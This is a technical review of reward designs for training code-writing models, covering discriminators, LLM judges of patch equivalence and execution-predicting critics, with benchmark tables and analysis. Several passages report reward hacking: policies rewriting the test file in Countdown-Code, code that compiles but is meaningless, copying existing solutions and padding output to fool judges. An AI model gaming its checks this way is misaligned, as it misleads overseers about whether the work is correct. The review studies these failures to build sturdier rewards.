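The main evaluation used MBJP, a set of 966 short Java problems with three tests each. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned every model on part of the set and tested it on the rest. They report pass@1, the average share of problems for which a single attempt passes all the tests, and pass@100, the share for which at least one of 100 attempts does. Their two main policies were CodeT5, with 770 million parameters, and CodeGen, with 350 million.

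| Training before fine-tuning | CodeT5, pass@1 | CodeT5, pass@100 | CodeGen, pass@1 | CodeGen, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 9.27 | 4.54 | 11.34 |
| Imitating CodeNetJava programs | 4.68 | 11.85 | 5.20 | 11.34 |
| Imitation, with penalties for compiler errors | 5.93 | 12.88 | 5.03 | 12.88 |
| CodeRL with a compiler-only reward | 4.15 | 12.88 | 3.62 | 9.28 |
| RLCF, discriminator frozen | 6.60 | 16.49 | 5.04 | 13.91 |
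| RLCF, discriminator updated | 6.32 | 16.49 | 5.08 | 13.40 |

The pass@100 figures are all multiples of 1/194, which suggests a test set of 194 problems. If so, RLCF raised the number of problems CodeT5 could solve from 18 to 32, and the number for CodeGen from 22 to 26. The gain for CodeT5 is large, but CodeGen's gain of four problems could easily be chance.

Some of the improvement comes from training on more Java. RLCF starts by training the policy to imitate CodeNetJava programs, so the imitation-only model in the second row of the table is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, CodeT5 gained nine problems instead of fourteen. CodeGen still gained four, but its pass@1 was slightly lower with RLCF than with imitation alone.

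The compiler-only result for CodeGen is the clearest example of reward hacking here. Le and colleagues designed CodeRL to use test results, but Jain and colleagues used it with a reward only for code that compiled. The share of CodeGen's attempts that compiled rose from 60.68% to 72.39%, while its pass@1 fell from 4.54% to 3.62%. With RLCF, nearly as many attempts compiled (71.82%), and pass@1 rose.

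Jain and colleagues also illustrate what each half of the reward does alone. With only the discriminator, the policy produced code that was close to the reference but contained trivial errors. With only the compiler, it produced code that compiled but made no sense. A program that ends immediately, for example, compiles without errors. The discriminator penalizes such programs, and the compiler catches errors, like an undeclared variable, that hardly change a program's general appearance.

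Still, the gap between RLCF and the CodeRL variant doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the two also use different training algorithms and only RLCF cuts programs off at the first error. In a better comparison, Jain and colleagues changed only the discriminator's preparation. They ran RLCF on CodeT5 with a discriminator that had not trained on the policy's completions beforehand and had to learn during reinforcement learning. Pass@100 fell from 16.49% to 13.40%, or from 32 problems to 26, even though slightly more attempts compiled. So a better discriminator seems to have made more programs correct, rather than just making more of them compile.

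Updating the discriminator during reinforcement learning made almost no difference. The frozen version did slightly better on most measures of correctness on MBJP, and the updated version did slightly better on MathQA, a set of arithmetic word problems. Jain and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting kept the policy so close to its starting point that the original discriminator remained good enough, or that adversarial training is hard to get right. The updated discriminator may also have changed little because the learning rate during reinforcement learning was one twentieth of the rate used to prepare it.

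Results on other benchmarks vary. On a Java version of HumanEval with 161 problems, RLCF raised CodeT5's pass@100 only from 11.18% to 11.80%, a difference of one problem. GPT-2, an older model trained on web pages instead of code, rose from 7.45% to 13.66%. On MathQA, where almost every program compiles, GPT-2's pass@1 rose from 3.26% to 7.71% and CodeT5's from 10.28% to 12.69%. Jain and colleagues reasonably argue that the MathQA gains can't come from better compilation. The gains could still come partly from the extra Java training, particularly for GPT-2, since the imitation baseline covers only CodeT5 and CodeGen.

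Even the improved policies mostly wrote incorrect programs. After RLCF, about 63% of CodeT5's attempts on MBJP compiled and 6% passed the tests, so roughly nine in ten of the programs that compiled still failed. A discriminator's accuracy matters most on such programs.

### Adversarial imitation after RLCF

RLCF adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016 for learning from an expert's behaviour without a hand-written reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes their method as a loop that alternately updates a learner and a discriminator, with each one's progress making the other's task harder. In one step, reinforcement learning uses the discriminator's scores to improve the learner. In the next, the learner stays fixed while the discriminator retrains on the expert's behaviour and the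 learner's latest attempts.

According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), updating the discriminator only once per policy update leaves it under-trained, and its noisy scores make reward hacking more likely. RLCF's updated version uses this one-to-one schedule. The 2025 method instead makes several discriminator updates at a time, trains the discriminator on stored examples from earlier rounds and limits how extreme a reward can be. RLCF also limits its rewards, using tanh to keep every score between −1 and 1.

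In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the discriminator reads a question with the policy's answer and an expert's, reasons in writing, and then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. The policy earns the full reward if the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's and a partial reward for a tie. Unlike RLCF's subtraction, this design lets the expert's answer change how candidates rank.

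On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, in which the discriminator compares answers side by side. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the discriminator was given one answer at a time, to 38.6% when ties were not allowed, and to 35.4% without stored examples from earlier rounds. The last result suggests that updating a discriminator helps only with precautions that RLCF lacked.

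Training with an automatic answer checker as the reward did better still, at 50.9%. The gap was much smaller on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four integers to make 24: the policy trained with the discriminator reached 54.4%, and the one trained with the checker reached 57.7%. Cai and colleagues point out that checking a Countdown answer is far easier than finding one, whereas checking a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem again. They did not test the method on code. Judging a program by reading it is probably closer to the DeepMath case, since the reader often has to trace what the program does.

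The most direct successor with results on code keeps the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs in short Python programs from programming competitions. They had 22,000 training examples, each with a problem description, a faulty program, unit tests and a human fix. The discriminator started as a copy of the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an added layer that estimates the probability that a person wrote the fix. The reward is

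$$R = \begin{cases} D(x, y') & \text{if } y' \text{ passes the tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this kind of gate, which Masud and colleagues recommend, the discriminator only has to judge fixes that already work.

Damani and colleagues compared the combined reward with each of its parts, the tests and the discriminator, on 500 test programs. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and tests alone also gave high accuracy. But the policy trained on tests alone tended to discard the faulty program and write a new one, despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator made the edits about as small as a person's. The discriminator alone also kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that correctness is hard to learn from examples of human fixes, arguing that the discriminator would otherwise have worked as a substitute for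 the tests.

The gate limits the penalty for unusual code without removing it. For a discriminator trained with the standard loss, the ideal score is

$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are again the probabilities that a person and the policy produce the program. In the earlier example, the correct loop would score 0.66 and the correct recursion 0.09. Training still favours the loop, but any correct program with a positive score beats every wrong one.

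Damani and colleagues also used the discriminator to reduce cheating in Countdown-Code, where the policy has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, its solution and an unchanged test file. The training reward came from running the solution against the returned test file, so a policy could cheat by rewriting the tests. Policies that first imitated demonstrations and then trained on this reward learned to cheat in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they multiplied the reward by the discriminator's score, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

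Cheating appeared briefly around the thirtieth training step and then faded. Damani and colleagues suspect that once it became common, the updated discriminator learned to recognise rewritten tests as the policy's work. A frozen discriminator could not have adapted, so RLCF's finding that updating the discriminator makes no difference may not hold for policies that change more during training.

Discriminators can also learn irrelevant features. When Damani and colleagues applied the method to story writing and showed the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training. Showing it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. For bug fixing, they removed only the policy's written reasoning and left the code unchanged, so the discriminator could reward small edits simply because human fixes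 are small, although most programmers also want small fixes.

RLCF's discriminator appeared to make programs more correct without tests, but the bug-fixing discriminator did not. This may be because rewarding resemblance to a reference helps less as the policy improves, as it does with textual similarity. CodeT5 solved about 4% of MBJP problems at the first attempt, while the bug-fixing policy already succeeded half the time. RLCF also used a compiler to remove invalid programs, while the discriminator-only reward for bug fixing had no outside check.

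## An agent that reads both patches and judges whether they are equivalent

RLCF's discriminator scores the generated program and the reference separately, and difflib compares their text but not their behavior. A human reviewer would read the two side by side, open the files they change and work out whether they behave differently. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra gave this job to an existing language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that tells it how to proceed and no additional training.

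The judge is an agent that can take up to 100 steps and run a command at each one. It can search the repository and read any file, including the tests. It cannot run the project's code, because the dependencies aren't installed, and it cannot use Git commands, which could reveal the project's history. It can run small scripts of its own, for instance to see how Python handles an odd regular expression. At the end, it answers yes or no to whether the test suite would give the same results for both patches.

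### The template

Ugare and Chandra compared two prompts. The standard prompt lets the agent reason however it likes before it answers. Agents with this prompt often skipped steps, for example by noticing that one patch changed extra files and simply assuming that no test depended on them. The other prompt, which Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal, contains a form that the agent must fill in:

1. **Definition.** The standard is equivalence modulo tests.
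2. **Premises.** The agent writes down what each patch changes and what behaviour the new tests check.
3. **Traces.** For each new test, the agent follows the code and states whether the test passes with each patch, and why. It does the same for older tests that the patches could affect differently.
4. **Counterexample.** To claim a difference, the agent must name a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To claim equivalence, it must explain why no such test exists.
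5. **Conclusion.** The answer has to follow from the definition and the traces.

The form makes the agent collect evidence before giving a verdict, but an agent can fill in every field and still describe the code wrongly.

### Two patches that only look equivalent

One of the test cases comes from Django. Its two-digit year format went wrong for years before 1000, so that the year 476 did not come out as 76. Two patches changed the same method. With the date's year shortened to `year`, their new lines are:

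```python
# Patch 1
return format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
return '%02d' % (year % 100)
```

In ordinary Python, both lines give 76. Patch 1 pads the year to 0476 and keeps the last two characters, while Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100. With the standard prompt, the agent reasoned this way and declared the patches equivalent.

With the semi-formal prompt, the agent looked up `format`. Django's date-formatting file defines its own function with that name, and Python uses a function defined in the same file before a built-in one. Django's version expects a date. Given the number 476 and the pattern `04d`, it interprets `d` as the day of the month, which a plain number doesn't have, so Patch 1 crashes on the test for early years, while Patch 2 passes.

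Neither patch contains the line of code that determines whether they are equivalent, so a judge that sees only the two patches could get this case right only by remembering Django's source code or by luck. In another Django case, the semi-formal agent found user-session tests that would fail because one patch left out a change to the session code. The agent with the standard prompt missed them.

The published answer for the date example has headings for method definitions and for the framework's behaviour that are not in the patch-equivalence template printed in the paper. The agent may have added them or worked from a more specific template.

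### Accuracy on pairs chosen to be hard

Most randomly chosen pairs of patches would be easy to tell apart, so Ugare and Chandra built a harder set from SWE-bench Verified. They took patches that different coding agents had written for the same issue and for which test results already existed. For the non-equivalent pairs, they chose patches that looked alike, according to both difflib and a language model's rating, although one resolved the issue and the other did not. In the equivalent pairs, both patches passed all the tests. Opus 4.5 judged all 170 pairs with each prompt:

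| | Standard prompt | Semi-formal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs judged correctly | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The template roughly halved the errors and took about 2.8 times as many steps. The percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. With those totals, false rejects fell from 22 to 7, but false accepts fell only from 15 to 12, which could be chance.

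So the template mostly helped the agent recognise when two different-looking patches do the same thing. It helped much less with finding hidden differences, so the Django example is less typical than its prominence in the paper suggests. This is a problem for a reward model because a policy can exploit false accepts.

### Accuracy against the developers' patches

To train a policy, the judge would compare each generated patch with the developers' own. Ugare and Chandra tested this on 200 randomly sampled patches by live-swe-agent, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Half of the patches were right and half were wrong, according to the tests. They compared four ways of using a model:

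| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent, standard prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent, semi-formal prompt | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Letting Opus explore the repository did not by itself increase the number of correct verdicts. With the standard prompt, the agent judged 174 patches correctly, one fewer than a single call that included the changed files. With the template, it judged 186 correctly. Sonnet showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Exploring added five correct verdicts, and the template added another 14.

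Ugare and Chandra also measured difflib, the text comparison behind SWE-RL's reward. They counted a patch as equivalent if its similarity to the developers' patch exceeded a threshold. With the best threshold they tried, 0.4, difflib was right on 73% of the patches. Because they chose the threshold on the same 200 patches, difflib would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The figure is also only a rough guide to difflib's value as a reward. SWE-RL has no threshold and compares attempts at the same issue, so difflib's value there depends on whether it gives the better attempt the higher score.

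The template's benefit was less consistent on other tasks. For a sample of 90 Java bugs, the agent had to include the faulty lines in its first five guesses. The template raised Opus's success rate from 43.3% to 47.8% but lowered Sonnet's from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how existing code behaves, Opus improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet's score barely changed. The patch experiment is better evidence for the template, since both models improved by at least six points.

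SWE-bench's issues and fixes may have been in both models' training data. Ugare and Chandra reply that this would affect every prompt equally, so the comparison between prompts still holds. That is a fair defence of the template, but the 93% itself could still be inflated, which matters to anyone who wants to use the judge as a reward for code outside its training data.

In both patch experiments, the agent could read the new tests that developers wrote to check the fix. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that this restricts the method to tasks with such tests. They announce an extension to tasks without them, but then move on to finding Java bugs and report no results with the tests hidden. The 93% result therefore applies where tests exist but running them is impractical. We can infer little from it about pull requests without usable tests, which SWE-RL can train on, because the agent would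 have to decide for itself which differences between two patches matter.

### What the agent gets wrong

Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the errors Opus still made with the semi-formal prompt. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the template. Sometimes the code called a function from an outside library whose source was unavailable, and the agent guessed what the function did from its name. In other cases the agent found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

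A longer trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the 15 code questions was whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a way for the directory to be empty and concluded that the check was necessary. Its account would have seemed thorough to someone who read nothing else, but the agent had missed that later code already handled this case.

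Because the template makes the agent state its claims one by one, a separate program could check some of them. Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tried this with program analysis tools on 20 questions about whether two programs are equivalent. The agent had judged eight of them wrongly, and the check caught six of those errors. Twenty questions are too few to estimate reliably how often the check catches errors, but this kind of check addresses errors that the template doesn't prevent.

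### How many accepted patches would be right

An accuracy of 89% or 93% on a test set with a fixed mixture of right and wrong patches doesn't say how far to trust an acceptance. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the policy's patches that are right to begin with. Let $p$ be this share, $a$ the probability that the judge accepts a right patch and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then

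$$\text{share of accepted patches that are right} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

On the curated pairs, the agent accepted a fraction $a$ = 0.93 of the equivalent pairs and $b$ = 0.171 of the non-equivalent ones. At those rates, if a policy writes 1,000 patches and 100 are right, the judge accepts about 93 of the right ones and about 154 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 38% of the accepted patches are then right, although the judge is correct about most patches of either kind.

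| Right patches among 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 86 | 84% |
| 300 | 279 | 120 | 70% |
| 100 | 93 | 154 | 38% |
| 10 | 9 | 170 | 5% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Ugare and Chandra chose non-equivalent pairs that looked alike, and a policy's ordinary mistakes would often be easier to spot. The random sample of 200 patches is closer to real use, but the paper doesn't divide the agent's 14 errors on it into false accepts and false rejects. If they split evenly, about 60% of the accepted patches would be correct at the same base rate of one in ten. If all 14 were false accepts, the share would be 44%, and if none were, 100%.

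The judge can still be useful for training even if this share is low. At the curated rates, a correct patch gets an average reward of 0.93 and an incorrect one gets 0.17, so correct patches still gain probability on average. If the judge's errors were random, they would mostly slow training.

On a hard issue, a policy may make eight attempts that are all wrong. A test suite fails them all, so the group provides no training signal. A judge that accepts each wrong patch with probability 0.171, independently of the others, will accept at least one about 78% of the time, and training then reinforces a wrong patch. Over many issues, such mistakes could cancel out if they had nothing in common. But a judge that guesses a library function's behaviour from its name will tend to make the same mistake whenever the name is misleading, and a policy can learn to write code that triggers that mistake.

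### Whether this is reliable enough for a reward

Ugare and Chandra write that 93% accuracy approaches the reliability needed for a reward that doesn't execute code. They don't say what level is needed, and they didn't train a policy on the agent's verdicts. Their claim is based on accuracy over a fixed set of patches, none of which came from a policy trained to maximize reward from this agent.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would accept whatever the tests accept, including the patches that Kachroo and colleagues showed to differ from the developers' versions. This is because the template tells the agent to consider only edge cases that the existing tests exercise. An agent that notices a real bug outside the tests must therefore answer that the patches are equivalent. Without this instruction, the agent might reject correct patches over differences that nobody cares about. But the instruction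 removes the one advantage that a reader has over a test suite, which is the ability to catch faults that no test covers.

Other work also suggests caution about predicting what tests will do by reading them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model predicted that certain new tests would accept the reference patch and block a known exploit. Of the 61 predictions that could be checked by running code, 30 were wrong. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team built an agent to decide whether a task's tests match its description. The best version could run commands and see the developers' patch, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 81% against human labels.

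The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. It says language-model judges capture more of what the user wants than tests do, but a stronger policy can exploit them in more ways. In the team's experiments on web pages, a policy could manipulate judges that read only the source code by producing longer output. The team proposes to keep improving the judge alongside the policy. For Ugare and Chandra's agent, that would mean measuring its accuracy again on patches from each new version of the policy.

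An equivalence judge also sees only the finished patch. The Qwen Team reviewed its own coding agent's attempts and found that the agent had retrieved existing solution material in 4.3% of them. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. A judge that compares patches would give a copied fix full marks, as the tests did, so detecting the copying requires a record of the agent's actions.

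### Policies trained on a model's verdict

Nobody appears to have published a training run that uses the semi-formal agent's verdicts as the reward. Researchers at NVIDIA had already tried a much cheaper version of the idea, which they describe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). They wanted to avoid running a separate software container for every attempt, which had kept earlier training sets to about 10,000 tasks. Their reward for a patch is

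$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the patch cannot be parsed} \\ 0 & \text{if it leaves the code unchanged} \\ 1 & \text{if its text matches the developers' patch} \\ P(\text{yes}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here the reward is $P(\text{yes})$, the probability that Kimi-Dev-72B, a language model for code, assigns to "yes" when asked whether the generated patch and the developers' patch are similar in meaning. This takes one call and no exploration, and it produces a graded score, whereas Ugare and Chandra's agent gives only a verdict.

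In the final stage of training, this reward raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that a 14-billion-parameter model resolved from 39.6% to 43.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 33.3% to 38.5%. To see how much the judge contributed, the researchers trained an earlier 14-billion-parameter model with either the judge or text similarity. They also tried setting every score below 0.5 to zero. They evaluated each policy with the correct files supplied and with four files that a search had selected:

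| Reward | Resolved, correct files supplied | Resolved, files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The judge did best in both settings, but it beat the better version of text similarity by just 0.2 points in one and 0.7 in the other, which could be due to chance. These gaps are also surprisingly small if Kimi-Dev-72B is anywhere near as accurate as the single calls that Ugare and Chandra tested, which beat difflib by at least seven points. The policy may still have had simple things to learn, for which either reward was good enough. If so, the semi-formal agent's extra accuracy might help little at this stage and matter more for a stronger policy.

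Using the agent to score patches during training would certainly take more compute. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later NVIDIA project, scored 2,048 patches in each training step. Opus needed 38 steps on average to judge a patch against the developers' version, so scoring that many patches would take about 77,000 agent steps for every update of the policy. Ugare and Chandra do not compare the compute their agent uses with what is needed to build sandboxes and run the tests.

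*Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to rate patch quality, again because most tasks had no environment for running the patches. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved rose modestly, from 41.9% to 44.3% with a fixed repair procedure and from 49.8% to 50.8% when the policy worked as an agent.

The researchers ignored every issue for which no attempt scored above 0.5, because they had found that such issues made training less stable and less effective. This fits the concern that score differences on hard issues may be mostly noise. But if all 16 attempts at an issue are wrong and the judge mistakenly scores one above 0.5, the filter keeps the issue and training reinforces that patch.

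## Critics that predict test outcomes: from CodeRL to ExecuCritic

Most of the scorers so far compare a program with a reference solution. A critic instead predicts what would happen if the program ran. Its training labels come from real runs, so a correct program counts as correct even if its style is unusual. The critics in this section supplement execution during the policy's training rather than replace it.

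### How CodeRL divides one result among many tokens

Le and colleagues added a critic to CodeRL because a test-based reward treats every token alike, even when a single extra space is all that stops a program from running. They wanted the critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the result.

The critic is a smaller language model than the policy. It reads the problem description $D$ and a program $W$, and produces a vector $h_t$ for each token of the program. To judge the whole program, it merges these vectors into one by keeping the largest value in each position. A final layer turns the merged vector into probabilities for the four possible outcomes, from compile error to passed test. Training minimises

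$$L_{\text{critic}} = -\log p_\phi(u \mid W, D)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $u$ is the outcome that actually occurred. The loss is 0.69 if the critic gave that outcome a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9.

To get a value for a single token, CodeRL skips the merging step and applies the final layer to $h_t$ alone. The token's value $q_t$ is the probability that this assigns to the actual outcome $u$. The policy's gradient then becomes

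$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(W) - r(W^b)\big) \sum_t q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D)\Big]$$

Here $r(W)$ is still the reward from the real tests. The baseline $W^b$ is the program the policy writes when it picks the most probable token at every step.

Suppose a sampled program fails a test and gets a reward of −0.3, while the baseline program crashes and gets −0.6. The sampled program is still wrong, but its reward is 0.3 higher than the baseline's. The update is therefore multiplied by 0.27 for a token with a value of 0.9, and by 0.03 for a token with a value of 0.1.

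Since $q_t$ always lies between 0 and 1, the critic can shrink a token's update but never reverse it. Whether training makes a program more or less likely depends only on the test results, and a bad critic can only give tokens the wrong weights. The critic also can't help when the sampled program and the baseline both fail a test, because the difference in reward is zero, so the update is zero whatever the critic predicts.

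### What the critic added on APPS

Le and colleagues evaluated CodeRL on the 5,000 test problems of APPS. Their policy, a 770-million-parameter CodeT5, had already trained to imitate correct solutions. They then compared several ways of continuing, without using a critic at test time:

| Further training | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| More imitation | 1.50% | 2.26% |
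| Test rewards, all tokens weighted equally | 1.62% | 2.44% |
| Test rewards, weight falling steadily from first token to last | 1.64% | 2.58% |
| Test rewards, critic's weights, no baseline | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Test rewards, critic's weights and baseline | 2.20% | 3.10% |

Only the full method improved on the starting model, from 100 solved problems to 110. Most of the other versions probably overfitted, since the reinforcement learning runs also included more imitation of the same solutions. The model solved 29 more problems with the critic than with equal weights. Smaller updates alone don't explain this gain, because steadily falling weights also make updates smaller and solved only one more problem than equal weights. However, these differences are only about half a percentage point, and Le and colleagues report no repeated runs.

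CodeRL's headline results are higher, at 2.69% for pass@1 and 20.98% for pass@1000. They depend on a second critic, which is used at test time and predicts only pass or fail. The system first runs a batch of programs on the example tests in the problem statement. If some pass, the critic estimates after each token how likely the program is to succeed, and the policy rewrites everything after the most promising point. If none pass, the critic picks the most promising failed program, and a separate repair model rewrites it using the error message.

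One problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two factorials. The first program was correct but ran out of time because it computed both factorials. The rewritten program computed only the factorial of the smaller number, which is the answer.

Rewriting the passing programs raised pass@1000 from 17.78% to 19.36%, and adding repair raised it to 20.98%, a total gain of 160 problems. Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* that most of CodeRL's improvement seems to come from this test-time procedure, which generates many extra programs, rather than from its reinforcement learning.

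Le and colleagues say little about how accurate the training critic was. They report that a critic built on the smallest GPT-2 model predicted outcomes with over 75% accuracy on generated programs. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of each outcome, because if three-quarters of the programs failed a test, a critic that always answered "failed test" would reach 75%.

The critic could also have learned to recognise human code. Its training set included the APPS reference solutions, about 23 per problem, all labelled as passing. If few of the policy's own programs passed, most of the passing examples were human-written, and the critic could have classified many of them correctly by style. Le and colleagues don't report its accuracy on correct programs written by the policy, which would show whether it relied on style.

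### Why a fixed critic loses accuracy

CodeRL trains its critic on programs from the policy after imitation learning, then keeps the critic fixed while reinforcement learning changes the policy. The critic's accuracy can fall even if it remains equally good at detecting each kind of error. For example, a critic that detects 90% of missing imports but only 50% of logic errors will detect 82% of all failures if 80% are missing imports and the rest are logic errors. If training then removes most of the missing imports, so that logic errors make up 80% of the remaining failures, the critic will detect only 58% of them.

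As the policy changes, it also writes programs unlike any in the critic's training set. If the critic's score affects the reward, training favours the programs that the critic overrates.

Gorinski and colleagues therefore updated their critic together with the policy. They also objected to using a critic on single tokens after training it on merged vectors. When they tried token values of this kind in early experiments, training often got worse. Their own critic estimates a single reward for each program, and they subtract this estimate from the actual test reward.

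They ran both methods on the same 300-million-parameter model and tested them on 500 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Pass@1 was 24.2% with CodeRL's training method and 25.5% with theirs, up from 15.6% before training. This is weak evidence for updating the critic, because their method also saved passing solutions and trained on them again. Without the saved solutions or the penalty for drifting from the starting model, their method's pass@1 was 24.2%, the same as CodeRL's.

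They also asked whether their critic could tell good working code from bad. Across 62 problems with several correct solutions, the critic's highest-rated solutions scored 33.5377 on average and its lowest-rated scored 33.5375. For the Fibonacci problem, the critic rated a recursive solution highest and a loop lowest, with an equally small difference, so it hardly penalised either way of writing the function. But the paper gives the same two scores for this problem as for the average of all 62. Unless that is a misprint, the critic may have given nearly every correct program the same score, whatever the problem or the code.

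Older programs also bias the gradient as the policy changes, because the formula assumes that programs come from the current policy. Human solutions bias it for the same reason. *B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by learning a value function, which estimates the eventual reward from adding each possible token to an unfinished program. This function can be trained on programs from any source, using the same four rewards as CodeRL. But the number of possible unfinished programs is enormous, and a standard version of the method got steadily worse even on its own training problems. To stabilize training, Yu and colleagues derived the starting values from a pretrained model's token probabilities and made the updates more cautious.

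### ExecuCritic: using the critic only as far as it agrees with the tests

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, September 2026) trains the policy and the critic together on the same programs. Both use the same language model, whose weights stay fixed, and each has its own small set of additional trainable weights.

For each problem, the policy writes eight programs and a sandbox runs them all. The critic reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and then gives a verdict of pass or fail. The probability that it assigns to "pass" is the program's score. Three terms in its training loss compare its output with what happened in the sandbox:

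- **Verdict:** the critic should assign a high probability to the actual result.
- **Margin:** when some programs passed and others failed, each passing program should score at least 0.2 higher than each failing one.
- **Diagnosis:** for a failed program, the critic should name the type of failure, such as a wrong import, a timeout or a failed assertion.

The policy trains with a modified form of GRPO. Let $A_i$ be program $i$'s test result after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and let $S_i$ be the critic's score after the same adjustment. The policy's update uses

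$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\, \rho\, S_i$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores within the group. It is close to 1 when the critic ranks the passing programs above the failing ones, and close to 0 when its ranking has nothing to do with the results.

Take a group in which one program of the eight passes. The critic gives it 0.9, gives one of the failing programs 0.7 and gives the other six 0.2. Using Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$ is 0.76, and the values are:

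| Program | Tests alone, $A_i$ | With the critic, $\tilde{A}_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, critic's score 0.9 | 2.65 | 3.43 |
| Fails, critic's score 0.7 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| Each of the other six failures | −0.38 | −0.59 |

The second program's value is now positive, so training makes it more likely even though it failed. This helps if the program is one line away from correct, because tests alone would score it the same as the six worse programs. If the program only looks correct, the critic has caused a false accept. The passing program still has by far the highest value, which limits the damage.

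A critic that contradicts the tests has little influence, and most of that influence is in the right direction. Suppose the critic instead gives a failing program 0.9 and the other seven, including the one that passes, 0.2. Then $\rho$ is −0.14, so the critic's term is small and has its sign reversed, and it lowers the failing program's value from −0.38 to −0.57.

The formula gives every token in a program the same $\tilde{A}_i$, so the critic distinguishes between programs rather than between tokens, as CodeRL's critic does. Cao and He nonetheless present the formula as a solution to credit assignment, the problem of finding which part of a program caused the result. When all eight programs fail, there is also no ranking of results to compare with the critic's scores, so $\rho$ is undefined. Cao and He don't say what they do then. If they set it to 0, the natural choice, the hardest problems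 provide no training signal, just as with tests alone.

### How well ExecuCritic worked

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B. The comparison policy trained with test rewards alone and wrote 16 programs per problem, compared with eight for ExecuCritic. ExecuCritic averaged 48.3% over six programming benchmarks, and the comparison policy averaged 44.9%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, ExecuCritic resolved 18.3% and the comparison policy resolved 14.6%. Over three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for this gain was 1.9 to 5.5 points. ExecuCritic also matched the comparison policy's final accuracy after about 240 of the 400 training steps.

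Cao and He label the benchmark scores pass@1, but their system gets more than one attempt. At test time, it uses the critic to choose which of several programs to run and to give feedback if they fail. Cutting this from three rounds to one lowered the average score from 48.3% to 46.9%. A fairer comparison gives both policies the same number of sandbox runs per problem. With two runs, ExecuCritic scored 45.8% and the policy trained on tests alone scored 43.2%. With eight, the scores were 48.3% and 44.9%.

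They also removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Six-benchmark average | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| Critic has no effect on the policy's training | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Critic's score always counts in full ($\rho = 1$) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the policy | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| No margin between passing and failing programs | 46.3% | 16.1% |
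| No training on failure types | 46.7% | 16.4% |

Using the critic in training adds 3.1 points to the average. Most of that gain disappears if the critic's score always counts in full, or if the critic is trained before the policy instead of with it. The second result is better evidence than Gorinski and colleagues' comparison that a critic has to be updated as the policy changes, because the experiment changes less about the method. Both results also suggest that an unreliable critic loses most of the benefit here but doesn't make training worse, since even these versions did slightly better than the one trained without a critic.

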